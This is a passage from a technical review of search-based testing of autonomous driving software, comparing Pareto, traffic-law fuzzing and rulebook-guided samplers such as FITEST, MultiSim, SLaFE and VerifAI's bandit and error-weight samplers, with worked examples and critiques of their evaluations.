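Each part has a maximum of 1 after rescaling, so the stages can't overlap. In effect, every objective has a small priority order within it, but FITEST doesn't rank the objectives against one another.

Each simulation took up to a few minutes, so MOSA with its standard population of 50 needed more than a day for ten generations. FITEST therefore keeps only the run closest to meeting each unmet objective, and its population shrinks as it meets more of them. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues ran FITEST 20 times for 12 hours on each system, and repeated this with two simpler kinds of objective. They counted a failure only if the full system violated a requirement that the responsible feature satisfied when it ran alone.

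| Objectives | Failures found, system 1 | Failures found, system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three stages | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| Branch and requirement only | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Branch only | 0.4 | 1.8 |

Every search reached every branch, so executing all the code was not enough to reveal the faults. IEE's engineers examined four randomly chosen failures and confirmed that they had not known about them. All three variants used the same algorithm, so the experiment compares objectives and does not test whether FITEST beats NSGA-II or a ranked search.

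SAMOTA, a later descendant of MOSA, runs fewer simulations by using surrogate models, which are fast approximations that it fits to earlier runs. Searching for one test per objective also suits neural networks with many outputs, and the dissertation *Scalable and Practical Automated Testing of Deep Learning Models and Systems* applies many-objective search to them.

These algorithms can stop too early for some purposes, because they search for a failure of each rule but not for the worst failure or for a run that breaks several rules at once. Five runs that each bring the ego vehicle too close to a different car would meet MOSA's goal as well as one run that brings it too close to all five.

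### Simulators as objectives

Pareto search suits objectives that nobody would want to rank. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) gives the example of a lane-keeping system tested on a 70-metre road with three bends. The car left its lane in two simulators but not in a third, so an engineer can't tell whether the software or the simulator caused the failure.

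The MultiSim tool runs every test in two simulators and treats the score from each as a separate objective. It also minimises the difference between the scores, which steers the search away from tests that appear dangerous in one simulator and safe in the other. The experiments used pairs drawn from three simulators to test three lane-keeping systems, and a failure counted as valid if it occurred in all three simulators.

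On average, 70 percent of the failures MultiSim found were valid, compared with 47 percent for a search in a single simulator and 65 percent for an earlier method that searches in two simulators separately and then merges the results. The gain over merging was small and depended on the pair of simulators. With one pair, MultiSim had about the same share of valid failures but found many more of them, and with another it was less efficient. Agreement between simulators is also only indirect evidence about real roads, since all three may share a simplification.

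Many testing tools for autonomous driving also make variety an objective, including MOSAT, a multi-objective tool for Baidu's Apollo driving software. Tang and colleagues think this helps only a little, because the search can't leave the family of situations that an engineer has defined. If the scenario program describes a car cutting in from the right, the search won't produce a pedestrian. Their own tool uses language models to turn accident reports into new families of situations, and searches each one separately.

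### Does the front cover the failures?

Run F's disappearance is an example of a general problem. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) argue in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* that a Pareto search can't cover the whole region of inputs that cause failures. With two scores, the failing runs fill an area on a graph of one score against the other, and the front is only a curve along the edge of that area. With m scores, the failures can fill m dimensions and the front at most m − 1. The inputs behind the front should therefore form a thin slice of all the inputs that fail.

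This argument works best when there are more inputs than scores. The set of inputs behind the front can have as many dimensions as the input space, although Sorokin and colleagues claim it always has at least one fewer. For example, if one input x runs from 0 to 1 and the two scores are x and 1 − x, every value of x is on the front. With 19 rules and a few inputs, the front could cover most of the failures, but only because the sorting no longer distinguishes between runs.

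The experiments used fewer scores than inputs. The first system tested was an automated valet parking system, with a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstacle. The search varied the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and when the pedestrian set off. The two scores measured how close the car came to the pedestrian and how fast it was going at that moment. The second system was a neural network that classifies handwritten digits.

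To measure coverage, Sorokin and colleagues first simulated a regular grid of 25 values per input, which required 15,625 runs and took about 43 hours. They then measured the average distance from each failing grid point to the nearest failure that a search had found, so a lower score means better coverage. In an illustration with two separate failure regions, a search that found many failures in one region and none in the other scored 0.237. A search that found a few failures in each region scored 0.163, and one that found many in both scored 0.084.

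NSGA-II had a budget of 2,000 simulations for the parking system (50 generations of 40) and 1,000 tests for the digits. Random search had the same budget, and each search ran ten times. The count included all the failures a search found, not just those on its final front, which favored NSGA-II.

Random search still covered the failures better than NSGA-II on the digits under all three definitions of failure. On the parking system, it did better under the loosest definition and equally well under the two stricter ones. OMOPSO, a Pareto algorithm that imitates a swarm, did better than NSGA-II but no better than random search. Rewarding distance from earlier tests and replacing some dominated runs with random ones narrowed NSGA-II's gap to random search by 52.1 percent on average.

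The result is convincing for small problems. Two thousand random points in three dimensions are as dense as a grid with 12 to 13 values per input, so random search could hardly miss a large region. With ten inputs, the same budget would amount to about two values per input. Two thousand random runs would also have a 98 percent chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs, while a guided search might work its way towards it. Sorokin and colleagues expect their measure to be infeasible for larger systems because mapping the failures takes so many simulations, but those are the systems where a guided search should have the advantage.

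Earlier studies also differ in their results on diversity. Sorokin and colleagues cite a lane-keeping study in which random search produced more diverse tests than NSGA-II, and a study of a driving system in which a genetic algorithm produced more diverse failures than random search.

Pareto search does better when the front itself is the goal. *TESTNAV* (2026) looks for small disturbances to a system's input that badly reduce its performance, trading damage against fidelity to the original input. When the front was broad, its Pareto search recovered the true front more efficiently, with an area under the curve of 0.704, against 0.510 for random search and 0.557 for a greedy search on a single combined score. This is consistent with the parking result, because *TESTNAV* measures how much of the front a search finds, while Sorokin and colleagues measure how much it finds of the region behind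 the front.

One possible remedy is to learn where the failures are. *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines* combines NSGA-II with a classifier that identifies promising regions of the input space, and samples new tests there. Its evaluation, also on valet parking, is preliminary.

### Traffic laws one at a time

Traffic law suits an unranked search because it imposes many duties and mostly doesn't rank them. Several tools use fuzzing, which means repeatedly changing test inputs and running them until one causes a failure. LawBreaker and ABLE both translate laws into a formal language. LawBreaker treats each law as a separate target, while ABLE combines them into a single measure. VioHawk turns each law into a zone on the map that the car must not enter under certain conditions, such as a crosswalk while a pedestrian is on it, and tries to make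 the car enter it.

*LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea with a fuzzer called SLaFE. One language model extracts the participants and the violation from the text of a law, and another converts them into test conditions. The search scores each run by the share of the car's reachable area that lies inside the forbidden zone. If the car can reach 60 square metres and 15 of them are on the crosswalk, the score is 0.25. Placing another vehicle to block 30 square metres of legal road raises the score to 0.5.

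SLaFE also groups similar laws and shares promising tests among them. For example, a test in which the car nearly parks on a crosswalk may be a good starting point for finding one in which it parks too close to a crosswalk.

Liu and colleagues tested Apollo 7.0 in the LGSVL simulator against three Chinese and seven American rules. Each tool had three hours of computing time. The table shows how long each took to trigger a violation, in minutes and seconds, with a dash where it never did.

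| Law | LawBreaker | ABLE | VioHawk | SLaFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 33:53 | 13:32 | 10:10 | 3:24 |
| Yellow light | 24:12 | 26:24 | 3:19 | 2:35 |
| Overtaking without affecting the adjacent lane | – | – | 20:57 | 20:28 |
| Crosswalk where another vehicle has stopped | – | 27:41 | – | 2:11 |
| Crosswalk with a pedestrian | – | – | 5:22 | 3:29 |
| Parking on a crosswalk | – | – | 9:25 | 1:46 |
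| Parking within 20 feet of a crosswalk | – | – | 6:47 | 7:39 |
| Parking within 30 feet of a traffic light | – | – | 14:03 | 1:20 |
| Parking within 30 feet of a stop sign | – | – | 3:29 | 3:26 |
| Turning across a pedestrian's path | – | – | 7:22 | 4:21 |

SLaFE was the only tool to trigger all ten violations, taking 5.1 minutes on average. VioHawk found nine, with an average of 9.0 minutes. Three older fuzzers, which look mainly for collisions or basic violations, found one between them.

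However, the times for individual laws make SLaFE look faster than it is. SLaFE works on several laws together, and Liu and colleagues time each violation from the previous one. If the search breaks one law after 20 minutes and another after 21, the second gets a time of one minute, although the search had been collecting useful tests for 21. The totals are a fairer comparison. SLaFE took about 51 minutes for ten laws, and VioHawk took about 81 for nine. SLaFE is still ahead, but its time of 1 minute 20 seconds for parking near a traffic light is a poor measure of how hard that violation was to find.

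Sharing tests seems to help. When Liu and colleagues turned sharing off, SLaFE needed 11.7 simulations per law instead of 5.5 and failed on the crosswalk where another vehicle had stopped.

Blocking the legal road, as SLaFE does, might create situations that no car could handle. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that most searches for critical situations have this problem because they ignore the vehicle's real capabilities, such as its maximum braking. They call the resulting failures unjustified rejections. A car whose legal road SLaFE has blocked may still be able to stop, but testers have to check that before blaming the software.

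Counting how many of the ten laws a tool finds violated also gives every law the same weight. Failing to yield to a pedestrian and parking 29 feet from a stop sign each count as one violation, and a tool that found only the parking offences would score higher than one that found only the three crosswalk offences involving moving traffic. This count suits a manufacturer that must show compliance with each law, but not an engineer deciding what to repair first.

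### When to leave the rules unranked

An unranked search is the better choice when nobody can defend a ranking. The clearest example is a search across two simulators. The lower half of a rulebook may be another, since comparisons by human annotators gave no evidence on how comfort and progress should rank. If engineers invent an order, the search will allocate its simulations according to that order.

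Searching without priorities is also the better choice when the aim is to find a variety of failures, for example as many separate faults as possible early in development. With only a few inputs, random sampling is simpler than Pareto search, and in the parking experiment it covered the failures at least as well. With a long list of laws, an archive that keeps one failing run for each law is more useful than a Pareto front that contains almost every run. Pareto search is most useful with two or three scores, when the engineer wants to see the trade-off between them, such as how much clearance the car gives up to stay in its lane.

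Ranking objectives is most justified when simulations are slow and people agree on which rules matter most. At 20 seconds per run, a night of testing allows fewer than 2,000 runs. An unranked search would use some of them to find ever wider swerves around a stalled car, which few people would count as failures.

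## Search guided by priorities

Two samplers built on VerifAI use a rulebook to choose the next run. The first, published by Viswanadha and colleagues in 2021, keeps a list of the worst failures found so far and returns to the parameter values that produced them. Its successor, published by Chang and colleagues in 2024, reduces each failure to a single number. Both record which rules a run broke, but not how badly.

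### Slot machines and buckets

VerifAI's *Search Techniques* lists three active samplers, which use cross-entropy, simulated annealing and Bayesian optimisation. The cross-entropy sampler favours the parameter buckets that have already produced counterexamples. If an early run fails, the sampler may stay near that point and never find a worse failure elsewhere. VerifAI's *Multi-Objective Falsification* describes a new sampler that the developers added to reduce this sensitivity to the first results.

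The new sampler treats the choice of bucket as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and has a limited number of coins. Playing only the machine that has paid best so far risks missing a better one, and playing them all equally wastes coins on the poor ones. The upper confidence bound algorithm gives each machine a value

Q = μ + √(2 ln t / n),

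where μ is the reward recorded for the machine, n is the number of times the gambler has played it, and t is the number of the current round. The gambler plays the machine with the highest Q. The square root is an exploration bonus, which shrinks each time the gambler plays a machine and slowly grows while the gambler leaves it alone. In the sampler, each bucket is a machine, each run is a round, and counterexamples are the reward.

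Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) had already used a bandit algorithm in falsification to handle requirements that combine quantities of different scale, such as speed in kilometres per hour and engine revolutions per minute, where the larger numbers can hide the smaller ones. Viswanadha and colleagues instead use a bandit algorithm to search when objectives are ranked by priority.

After each run, their sampler compares the set of rules that the run broke with the sets on its list. If the rulebook ranks none of the listed sets as worse, the sampler adds the new set and removes any less severe sets, along with their points. If the run's set is now on the list, each bucket that supplied one of the run's parameters gains a point for that set. A bucket's reward is its total points across all the sets on the list. The list can hold several sets because the rulebook may leave them incomparable.

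### Six runs by hand

In the earlier example of the stalled car in fog, the search varies the ego vehicle's speed from 6 to 15 metres per second and its sight distance from 10 to 40 metres, with three buckets for each. The distance rule ranks above the lane rule, so a run that breaks both is the worst, followed by one that breaks only the distance rule and then one that breaks only the lane rule. The sampler first draws from every bucket once, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero. This takes three runs, and the sampler then chooses three more. The results are invented.

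| Run | Speed (m/s) | Sight (m) | Rules broken | List after the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12–15 | 20–30 | lane | lane |
| 2 | 9–12 | 10–20 | lane | lane |
| 3 | 6–9 | 30–40 | none | lane |
| 4 | 12–15 | 10–20 | distance | distance |
| 5 | 12–15 | 10–20 | distance and lane | distance and lane |
| 6 | 12–15 | 10–20 | distance | distance and lane |

These are the values of Q for the three speed buckets before each of the chosen runs, written as reward plus bonus:

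| Speed bucket (m/s) | Before run 4 | Before run 5 | Before run 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–9 | 0 + 1.67 | 0 + 1.79 | 0 + 1.89 |
| 9–12 | 1 + 1.67 | 0 + 1.79 | 0 + 1.89 |
| 12–15 | 1 + 1.67 | 1 + 1.27 | 1 + 1.09 |

Before run 4, the two faster speed buckets tie, and so do the two shorter sight distances. The sampler breaks ties at random and draws high speed and a short sight distance, a pair it has not tried. The car hits the stalled car without leaving its lane. Breaking the distance rule outranks breaking the lane rule, so the lane entry drops off the list, along with all its points. The middle speed bucket loses its only point and now looks no more promising than the slowest bucket, which has never produced a failure.

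In run 5, the sampler returns to high speed and short sight. The car swerves too late and breaks both rules, so this set of broken rules replaces the previous one. In run 6, the car crashes within the lane again, which is less serious than the listed set and earns no point. The fast bucket's bonus keeps falling as the sampler visits it. If run 7 doesn't break both rules either, the sampler will try a slower speed in run 8.

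### Two discrepancies in the 2021 paper

Viswanadha and colleagues write that the upper confidence bound algorithm picks the arm that minimises Q, but in the steps of their sampler it picks the arm with the largest Q. The steps must be right, because minimising Q would send the search to buckets with many visits and few failures. Chang and colleagues also describe the bandit as choosing the highest value.

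The other discrepancy matters more. The text defines a bucket's reward as the proportion of counterexamples found in it, but the steps add up points without dividing by the number of visits. In the example, the two versions choose differently at run 5. The fast bucket has one point from two visits, so with proportions its Q is 0.5 + 1.27 = 1.77, just below the 1.79 of the other buckets. The search would have moved to a slower speed and missed the double failure on that run.

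The difference is larger over a long search, because points can accumulate without limit, while the bonus for a bucket visited only once reaches just 3.7 after 1,000 runs. A bucket that collects four points for the listed set early would therefore outscore every bucket without points for the rest of the search, even if it never produced another counterexample. Someone who implements the sampler from the paper should divide the points by the number of visits.

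### Several simulators at once

Simulation is the slow part of the loop, and one run in a realistic simulator can take a minute or more. Viswanadha and colleagues therefore run several copies of the simulator in parallel with Ray, a Python library for distributing work between processes, and collect the results in a single error table. According to VerifAI's *Running Falsification in Parallel*, users only need to change the name of the falsifier class, and they can set the number of workers, which is five by default.

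They tested parallel search on seven scenario programs based on typical pre-crash situations listed by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. In one, an oncoming car turns left across the ego vehicle's path, and in another a pedestrian crosses the road unexpectedly. Each search lasted 30 minutes in CARLA and used only the 5-metre distance rule. Five workers completed 2.7 to 5.0 times as many runs as one worker, with an average of 3.9. Some programs end a run early when a certain condition holds, so the number of runs varied between scenarios.

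The extra runs also roughly halved the width of the confidence interval for the probability of failure. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so four times as many runs will halve it. Viswanadha and colleagues compare the narrower interval to doubling the coverage of the search space, but the width measures how precisely the engineer knows the failure rate, not how many different kinds of failure the search has found.

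An active sampler has less information when simulations run in parallel. With five running at once, it has to choose the parameters of each new run without the scores of the four still in progress. This delay matters little in a search of hundreds of runs, but it affects a large part of a search of thirty.

In the same seven scenarios, the bandit sampler found more counterexamples than the Halton sampler and slightly fewer than the cross-entropy sampler, but its samples were more varied than the cross-entropy sampler's. These tests used only one rule, so they show how the bandit sampler balances exploration against returning to known failures, but they don't test the ranking of rules.

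### Five cars at an intersection

Viswanadha and colleagues tested the ranking on the intersection program, with five other cars and a separate 5-metre rule for each. They compared a rulebook with no priorities, one with all five rules in a chain, and one with a partial order.

| Rulebook | One simulator | Five in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 4 of 5 rules broken | 5 of 5 |
| Partial order | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
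| No priorities | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The search that merged the five rules into one found no counterexample, but it used the cross-entropy sampler, so both the sampler and how the rules were handled changed at once. The merged rule also gives a sampler very little to learn from, because a run that comes too close to four cars still counts as safe. Keeping the rules separate was enough to find violations of three or four rules, and ranking them added one more.

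It is hard to see why these priorities should have helped. All five rules are the same distance rule applied to different cars, and there is no reason to care more about the first car than the fourth. Since the order is arbitrary, the gain can't come from the engineer's judgement about what matters.

A more likely explanation is that any ranking makes the sampler concentrate on fewer buckets. Without priorities, one set of broken rules outranks another only if it contains the other. The list can then hold up to ten sets, such as all ten pairs of cars, and the buckets that produced any of them get points. When the rules are ranked in a chain, any two sets can be compared, so the list holds only one set and all the points go to the buckets that produced it.

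The difference could also be due to chance. Viswanadha and colleagues don't report repeated trials for this test or the number of runs in each search, and a single lucky run could account for one extra rule. They suggest turning a partial rulebook into random chains that respect its priorities and testing how well this works in practice. Running the unranked version of the intersection test with several random chains would show whether the concentration alone explains the result.

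### One number for each failure

Chang and colleagues see two weaknesses in the bandit sampler. It uses only the worst failures found so far, and it awards one point for any listed failure, however serious. In their example, five rules form a chain with rule 5 at the top. A search first finds a run that breaks rules 1 to 4, then one that breaks only rule 5. The second run is worse, so the sampler deletes everything it has learned about breaking the other four rules. To find a run that breaks all five, it has to rediscover the buckets that led to those earlier failures.

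The sampler gives each rule an error weight of 2^m, where m is the number of rules below it, so each rule outweighs all the rules below it combined. The error value of a run is the sum of the weights of the rules it breaks. In the five-rule chain, the weights are 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the run that breaks only the top rule scores 16 and the run that breaks the lower four scores 15.

Rules of equal rank have the same weight. If one rule ranks above two equal rules, which rank above a fourth, the weights are 8, 2, 2 and 1. A run that breaks the top rule, one of the middle rules and the bottom rule has an error value of 11 out of a possible 13. Dividing 11 by 13 gives the normalised error value, which is 0.85 here and always lies between 0 and 1.

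The sampler keeps two numbers for each bucket. E is the sum of the error values of all the runs that used the bucket. C starts at 1 and increases by the maximum possible error value with each visit, so E/C is roughly the average normalised error value of the bucket's runs. The sampler then chooses the bucket with the highest

Q = E/C + √δ · √(ln t / C),

where δ is a setting that controls how much the sampler explores.

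In the six runs past the stalled car, the distance rule weighs 2 and the lane rule 1, so the maximum error value is 3. With δ = 2, the speed buckets have these values before run 7:

| Speed bucket (m/s) | Error values of its runs | E | C | E/C | Bonus | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–9 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| 9–12 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.250 | 0.986 | 1.236 |
| 12–15 | 1, 2, 3, 2 | 8 | 13 | 0.615 | 0.547 | 1.162 |

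The new sampler would try the middle speed next, because it still remembers that this bucket once produced a lane violation. The bandit sampler has forgotten that and would return to the fastest bucket for the fourth time in a row, by 1.99 to 1.97. (The table takes t as the number of the next run. The printed algorithm raises t once for every parameter, which makes the bonuses larger but doesn't change the choice here.)

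Each visit to a bucket adds the maximum error value to C, so the exploration bonus shrinks as the rulebook gets longer. If the sampler has visited a bucket 20 times by run 100, with δ = 2, the bandit's bonus would be 0.68. The new sampler's bonus is 0.12 for a chain of five rules and less than 0.001 for a chain of 19, where every visit adds 524,287 to C. With a long rulebook, the sampler therefore almost stops exploring once it has visited every bucket, unless the engineer sets δ far higher. Chang and colleagues also describe a variant for rulebooks that the software builds during the search, which avoids this problem by adding the normalised error value to E and 1 to C.

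Both samplers also choose the bucket for each parameter separately. With six parameters and five buckets each, they track 30 buckets, although there are 15,625 combinations. This makes learning fast, but they can't learn that two parameters matter only together. If a car fails at high speed with a short sight distance and at low speed with a long one, but not in the other two cases, every bucket has the same failure rate and neither sampler can tell which buckets to favor.

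### The 2024 comparison

Chang and colleagues compared their sampler with the bandit and the Halton sampler in ten tests, eight with driving and two with a household robot that fetches a box and takes it to a person. Each test covers one segment of a scenario and has its own rulebook. They made 900 runs for each driving segment and 600 for each robot segment, split between three random seeds. The table shows the average normalised error value of all runs.

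| Segment | New sampler | Bandit | Halton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled car, 1 | 0.313 | 0.169 | 0.100 |
| Stalled car, 2 | 0.725 | 0.668 | 0.516 |
| Stalled car, 3 | 0.571 | 0.753 | 0.299 |
| Lane change, 1 | 0.351 | 0.283 | 0.289 |
| Lane change, 2 | 0.471 | 0.437 | 0.297 |
| Intersection, 1 | 0.547 | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Intersection, 2 | 0.819 | 0.706 | 0.760 |
| Intersection, 3 | 0.302 | 0.214 | 0.251 |
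| Robot, 1 | 0.743 | 0.776 | 0.748 |
| Robot, 2 | 0.836 | 0.824 | 0.822 |

The new sampler outperforms the bandit in eight of ten segments. The bandit does worse than the Halton sampler in three segments, although the Halton sampler does not learn from earlier runs.

The bandit most clearly beats the new sampler in the last segment of the stalled-car scenario, where 75.3 percent of its runs were counterexamples, against 57.1 percent for the new sampler. By then the ego vehicle has passed the obstacle and only the centre-line rule still applies. With one rule, every error value is 0 or 1, so the weights give the new sampler no advantage, and it is almost the same algorithm as a bandit that uses proportions. If Chang and colleagues ran that kind of bandit, the 18-point gap is probably chance. If their bandit adds up points instead, it would return to a failing bucket more persistently, which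 could explain the higher share. They don't report how much the results varied between seeds, so the smaller gaps in the table could also be chance.

The measure also favours the new sampler because that sampler tries to maximise the average error value, while the bandit tries to find ever worse sets of broken rules. A fairer measure for the bandit is the highest error value each search reached. On that measure, the new sampler, the bandit and the Halton sampler tie in every segment, so an engineer who wanted only one example of the worst failure could have used any of them.

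The new sampler produces the worst failures more often, and so probably sooner. In the first intersection segment, 7.7 percent of its runs reached the highest error value that any sampler found, against 1.0 percent for each of the others. At those rates, finding such a failure would take about 13 runs with the new sampler and about 100 with the others, a difference of half an hour at 20 seconds per run. The gap is much smaller in most of the other segments.

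Chang and colleagues also measured how badly the runs broke the rules in the lane-change scenario. In its second segment, the ego vehicle must keep its distance from two cars. The average violation scores for these two rules were 2.44 and 0.91 with the new sampler, 2.68 and 1.38 with the bandit, and 1.36 and 0.40 with the Halton sampler. The bandit had a lower average error value than the new sampler in this segment, but its runs came closer to both cars. Error values measure how often a search breaks the rules but not how severely.

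In the largest scenario, each run took 8.8 seconds on average with the new sampler, 11.2 with the bandit and 14.2 with the Halton sampler. Chang and colleagues take this as evidence that their algorithm is efficient. However, a Halton sequence takes almost no computing, so the Halton runs were probably slowest because the simulations themselves were longer.

Raising δ spreads the samples more evenly but lowers the average error value. Chang and colleagues say that their sampler explores more widely than the bandit while finding more severe failures. However, the plot supporting the exploration claim uses δ = 8, while the driving comparisons in the table use δ = 2, so one setting probably won't provide both advantages in full.

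### When error values and the rulebook disagree

Chang and colleagues state without proof that if one counterexample falsifies more than another according to the rulebook, it has a higher error value. According to this report's own checks, the claim is true if the rulebook compares only which rules each run broke, but false under their definition, which compares violation scores.

A rule with m rules below it has weight 2^m. Those m rules can be listed so that each comes after any rules ranked below it. The first then has no rules below it, the second at most one, the third at most two, and so on, so their weights add up to at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(m−1) = 2^m − 1. Every rule therefore outweighs all the rules below it together.

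Suppose run x is strictly worse than run y, and ignore the rules that both runs broke. For every remaining rule that y broke, there is a higher one that only x broke. If we match each of y's rules with one of these higher rules, each of x's rules outweighs everything matched with it, so x has the higher error value. The argument doesn't require the rules to form a chain, so it also covers partial orders and rules of equal rank.

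With violation scores, a counterexample needs only two rules. Suppose rule 2 forbids collisions and ranks above rule 1. Rule 2's score is the impact speed in metres per second, and rule 1's score is how many metres the car strays from its lane.

| Run | Rule 2 | Rule 1 | Error value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a car at 5 m/s, stays in its lane | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Touches a car at 1 m/s, one metre out of its lane | 1 | 1 | 3 |

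The rulebook ranks a harder crash within the lane as worse than a light touch outside it, because the harder crash breaks the higher rule more badly, but the error values reverse this order. A search that follows the error values will therefore favour buckets that produce gentle bumps outside the lane over buckets that produce harder crashes within it. Two runs that break the same rules also get the same error value, even if one has an impact at 15 metres per second and the other at 5.

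One remedy is to split the collision rule into three levels. The top rule forbids impacts above 10 metres per second, the next forbids impacts above 5, and the lowest forbids any impact. A harder crash then breaks more rules and has a higher error value. But each extra level roughly doubles the maximum error value, which shrinks the exploration bonus further.

The error values also order runs that the rulebook leaves incomparable, because any two numbers can be compared. The example rulebook in VerifAI's documentation has five distance rules, numbered 0 to 4, one for each car. Rule 0 ranks above rule 2, rule 1 ranks above rule 3, and rules 2 and 3 both rank above rule 4. The weights are 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1. The rulebook doesn't rank rules 0 and 3 against each other, but a run that breaks only rule 0 has an error value of 4 and one that breaks only rule 3 has a value of 2, so the sampler treats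 the first as twice as bad.

Adding a rule can also change the relative weights of existing rules, even when their priorities stay the same. Suppose an engineer adds a comfort rule below rule 3. Rules 1 and 3 now each have one more rule below them, so their weights double to 8 and 4, while rule 0 stays at 4. A run that breaks only rule 1 used to tie with a run that breaks only rule 0, but now counts as twice as bad. The relative weights of incomparable rules therefore depend on how many rules the engineer wrote below each one.

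This is a minor problem for a sampler, which has to divide its runs between incomparable failures somehow. It is more serious when a report uses error values to measure severity, as in the ScenicRules benchmark. Chang and colleagues give an example in which a run that breaks the rules on collisions and right clearance has an error value of 8 + 1 = 9. An engineer comparing two such values should check whether the rulebook ranks the two runs.

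### Priorities and averages

The 2024 sampler averages error values over a bucket's runs, so it can steer the search away from violations of the most important rule even when the error values rank every pair of runs as the rulebook does. Suppose that, in the stalled-car example, distance has a weight of 2 and lane keeping a weight of 1. In thick fog, the car crashes in its lane in 40 percent of runs and stops safely in the rest. In light fog, it always crosses the line and passes the stalled car at a safe distance. The average error value is 0.8 for thick fog and 1 for light fog, so apart from the exploration bonus, the sampler prefers light fog. There it keeps finding the sensible drive that the ranking was supposed to give lower priority.

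The bandit sampler avoids this because crossing the line earns no more points once the sampler has found a crash. It follows the priorities strictly but discards what it recorded about lower rules. Its successor keeps all its records, but frequent minor failures can outweigh rarer serious ones. Steeper weights would reduce this problem. With a weight of 10 for distance, the average score in thick fog would be 4. But for any fixed weights, lane violations will outweigh crashes if crashes are rare enough.

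*Synthify*, the falsifier in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024), ignores the relative importance of requirements. It splits a specification into its separate requirements and attacks them one at a time. It usually picks the requirement with the lowest robustness in earlier attempts, which seems easiest to break, and occasionally explores another. The aim is to avoid wasting simulations on requirements that are much harder, or even impossible, to break.

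That objection to ranking is fair, because a well-built car will break its most important rules least often. But targeting the easiest rule to break would lead back to lane violations, and comparing robustness across rules would bring back the problem of units. The two ranked samplers avoid some of the wasted effort because they don't target a particular rule. They reward only the failures that occur, so if nothing can make the car crash, the search focuses on lower-priority rules.

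They also give no reward for near misses. A run in which the car misses a pedestrian by 10 centimetres gets the same reward as one in which it stops 10 metres away, so the ranking can't guide the search until the first crash.

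## Priorities that change during a drive

In the searches described so far, one rulebook applies for the whole run. This works poorly when a stalled car blocks the lane. Avoiding the stalled car matters more than staying in the lane when the two cars are close. But the moving car has no reason to enter the oncoming lane while the stalled car is still far away, or to stay there long after passing it. In 2024, Chang and colleagues proposed dynamic rulebooks, whose rules and priorities change with the state of the run.

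### Cutting a run into segments

A dynamic rulebook has a set of rules, a priority order and a transition function. Whenever the state changes, the function takes the current rules, their order and the new state, and returns the rules and order that apply next. It can add or remove rules and priorities, or reverse a priority. The rulebook stays fixed between changes, so a run splits into segments, and the monitor scores each segment by its own rulebook.

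For the blocked lane, the changes depend on a switching distance between the ego vehicle and the stalled car:

| Segment | Distance to the stalled car | Rules, highest first |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | at least the switching distance | lane, obstacle |
| Passing | less than the switching distance | obstacle, lane |
| Return | at least the switching distance again | lane |

Different rulebooks apply to a car 30 metres before the obstacle and a car 30 metres past it. The transition function can give different results for the same distance because it also takes the current rulebook as input. If the current rulebook is the one for passing, a distance of 30 metres leads to the return rulebook rather than back to the approach rulebook.

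Chang and colleagues' definition of when one run is worse than another applies only within a segment. If one run is worse in the approach segment and the other is worse in the passing segment, a dynamic rulebook doesn't rank the two runs overall.

### Separate samplers or a single one

Chang and colleagues built two searches. One gives each segment its own copy of the sampler that uses error values, with weights taken from that segment's rulebook. The approach, passing and return samplers take turns choosing the parameters, in that order, each for a set number of runs. Each run simulates the whole drive, so the passing sampler also controls the parameters that shape the approach. The engineer must know the sequence of rulebooks before the search begins.

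The other search uses a single sampler and builds the rulebooks from each trajectory after the simulation. It computes each segment's normalised error value, averages these values over the run, and assigns the average to the buckets that supplied the run's parameters. This allows the number and order of segments to differ between runs.

Averaging counts every segment equally, which can undo the priorities. Here are two invented runs past the stalled car, scored with the three rulebooks above:

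| Run | Approach | Passing | Return | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses the line early, passes with room to spare, returns late | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Stays in its lane and hits the stalled car | 0 | 0.67 | – | 0.33 |

The sampler would treat the untidy but safe pass as twice as bad as the crash. Chang and colleagues caution that normalised error values may not be suitable for comparisons across different rulebooks, and averaging over segments involves such a comparison.

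### Lane changes, intersections and a robot

Besides the blocked lane, Chang and colleagues wrote two scenarios for the ego vehicle. In the lane change, it must keep a safe distance from one car and, with lower priority, reach the left lane by overtaking a second car. Once in the left lane, it must keep a safe distance from a third car and, with lower priority, from the car it just overtook. These two segments have no rules in common.

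In the intersection scenario, the ego vehicle approaches an intersection, turns right while a pedestrian crosses, and drives on:

| Segment | Rules, highest first |
|---|---|
| Approach | distance from one car; drivable area; reaching the intersection; lane centre |
| Turn | distance from the pedestrian; distance from each of four cars (equal rank); drivable area; reaching the outgoing lane |
| Driving on | distance from each of three cars (equal rank); drivable area; lane centre |

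The error values show which rules the worst runs broke. In the approach segment, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the highest normalised value in any search was 0.733, or 11/15. Only 8 + 2 + 1 adds up to 11, so the car came too close to the other car, never reached the intersection and strayed from the lane centre, but stayed in the drivable area. The highest values in the other two segments also correspond to breaking every rule except the drivable-area rule.

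Another scenario tests a central manager that lets cars through an intersection in order of arrival. When a car joins a queue of four, the rulebook gains four distance rules, one for each car already there, and a lower-ranked rule requiring the new car to leave after the one before it. When a car leaves, its rules are removed. The arrival order varies between runs, so only the single sampler can handle this scenario.

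Every run broke at least one rule, the highest normalised error value was 0.959, and the search found more than 100 types of counterexample. Chang and colleagues report no results for other samplers on this scenario, so the figures don't show whether the search did better than random sampling. The 100 percent failure rate may also mean that the safe distance is too large for cars queuing at the same intersection.

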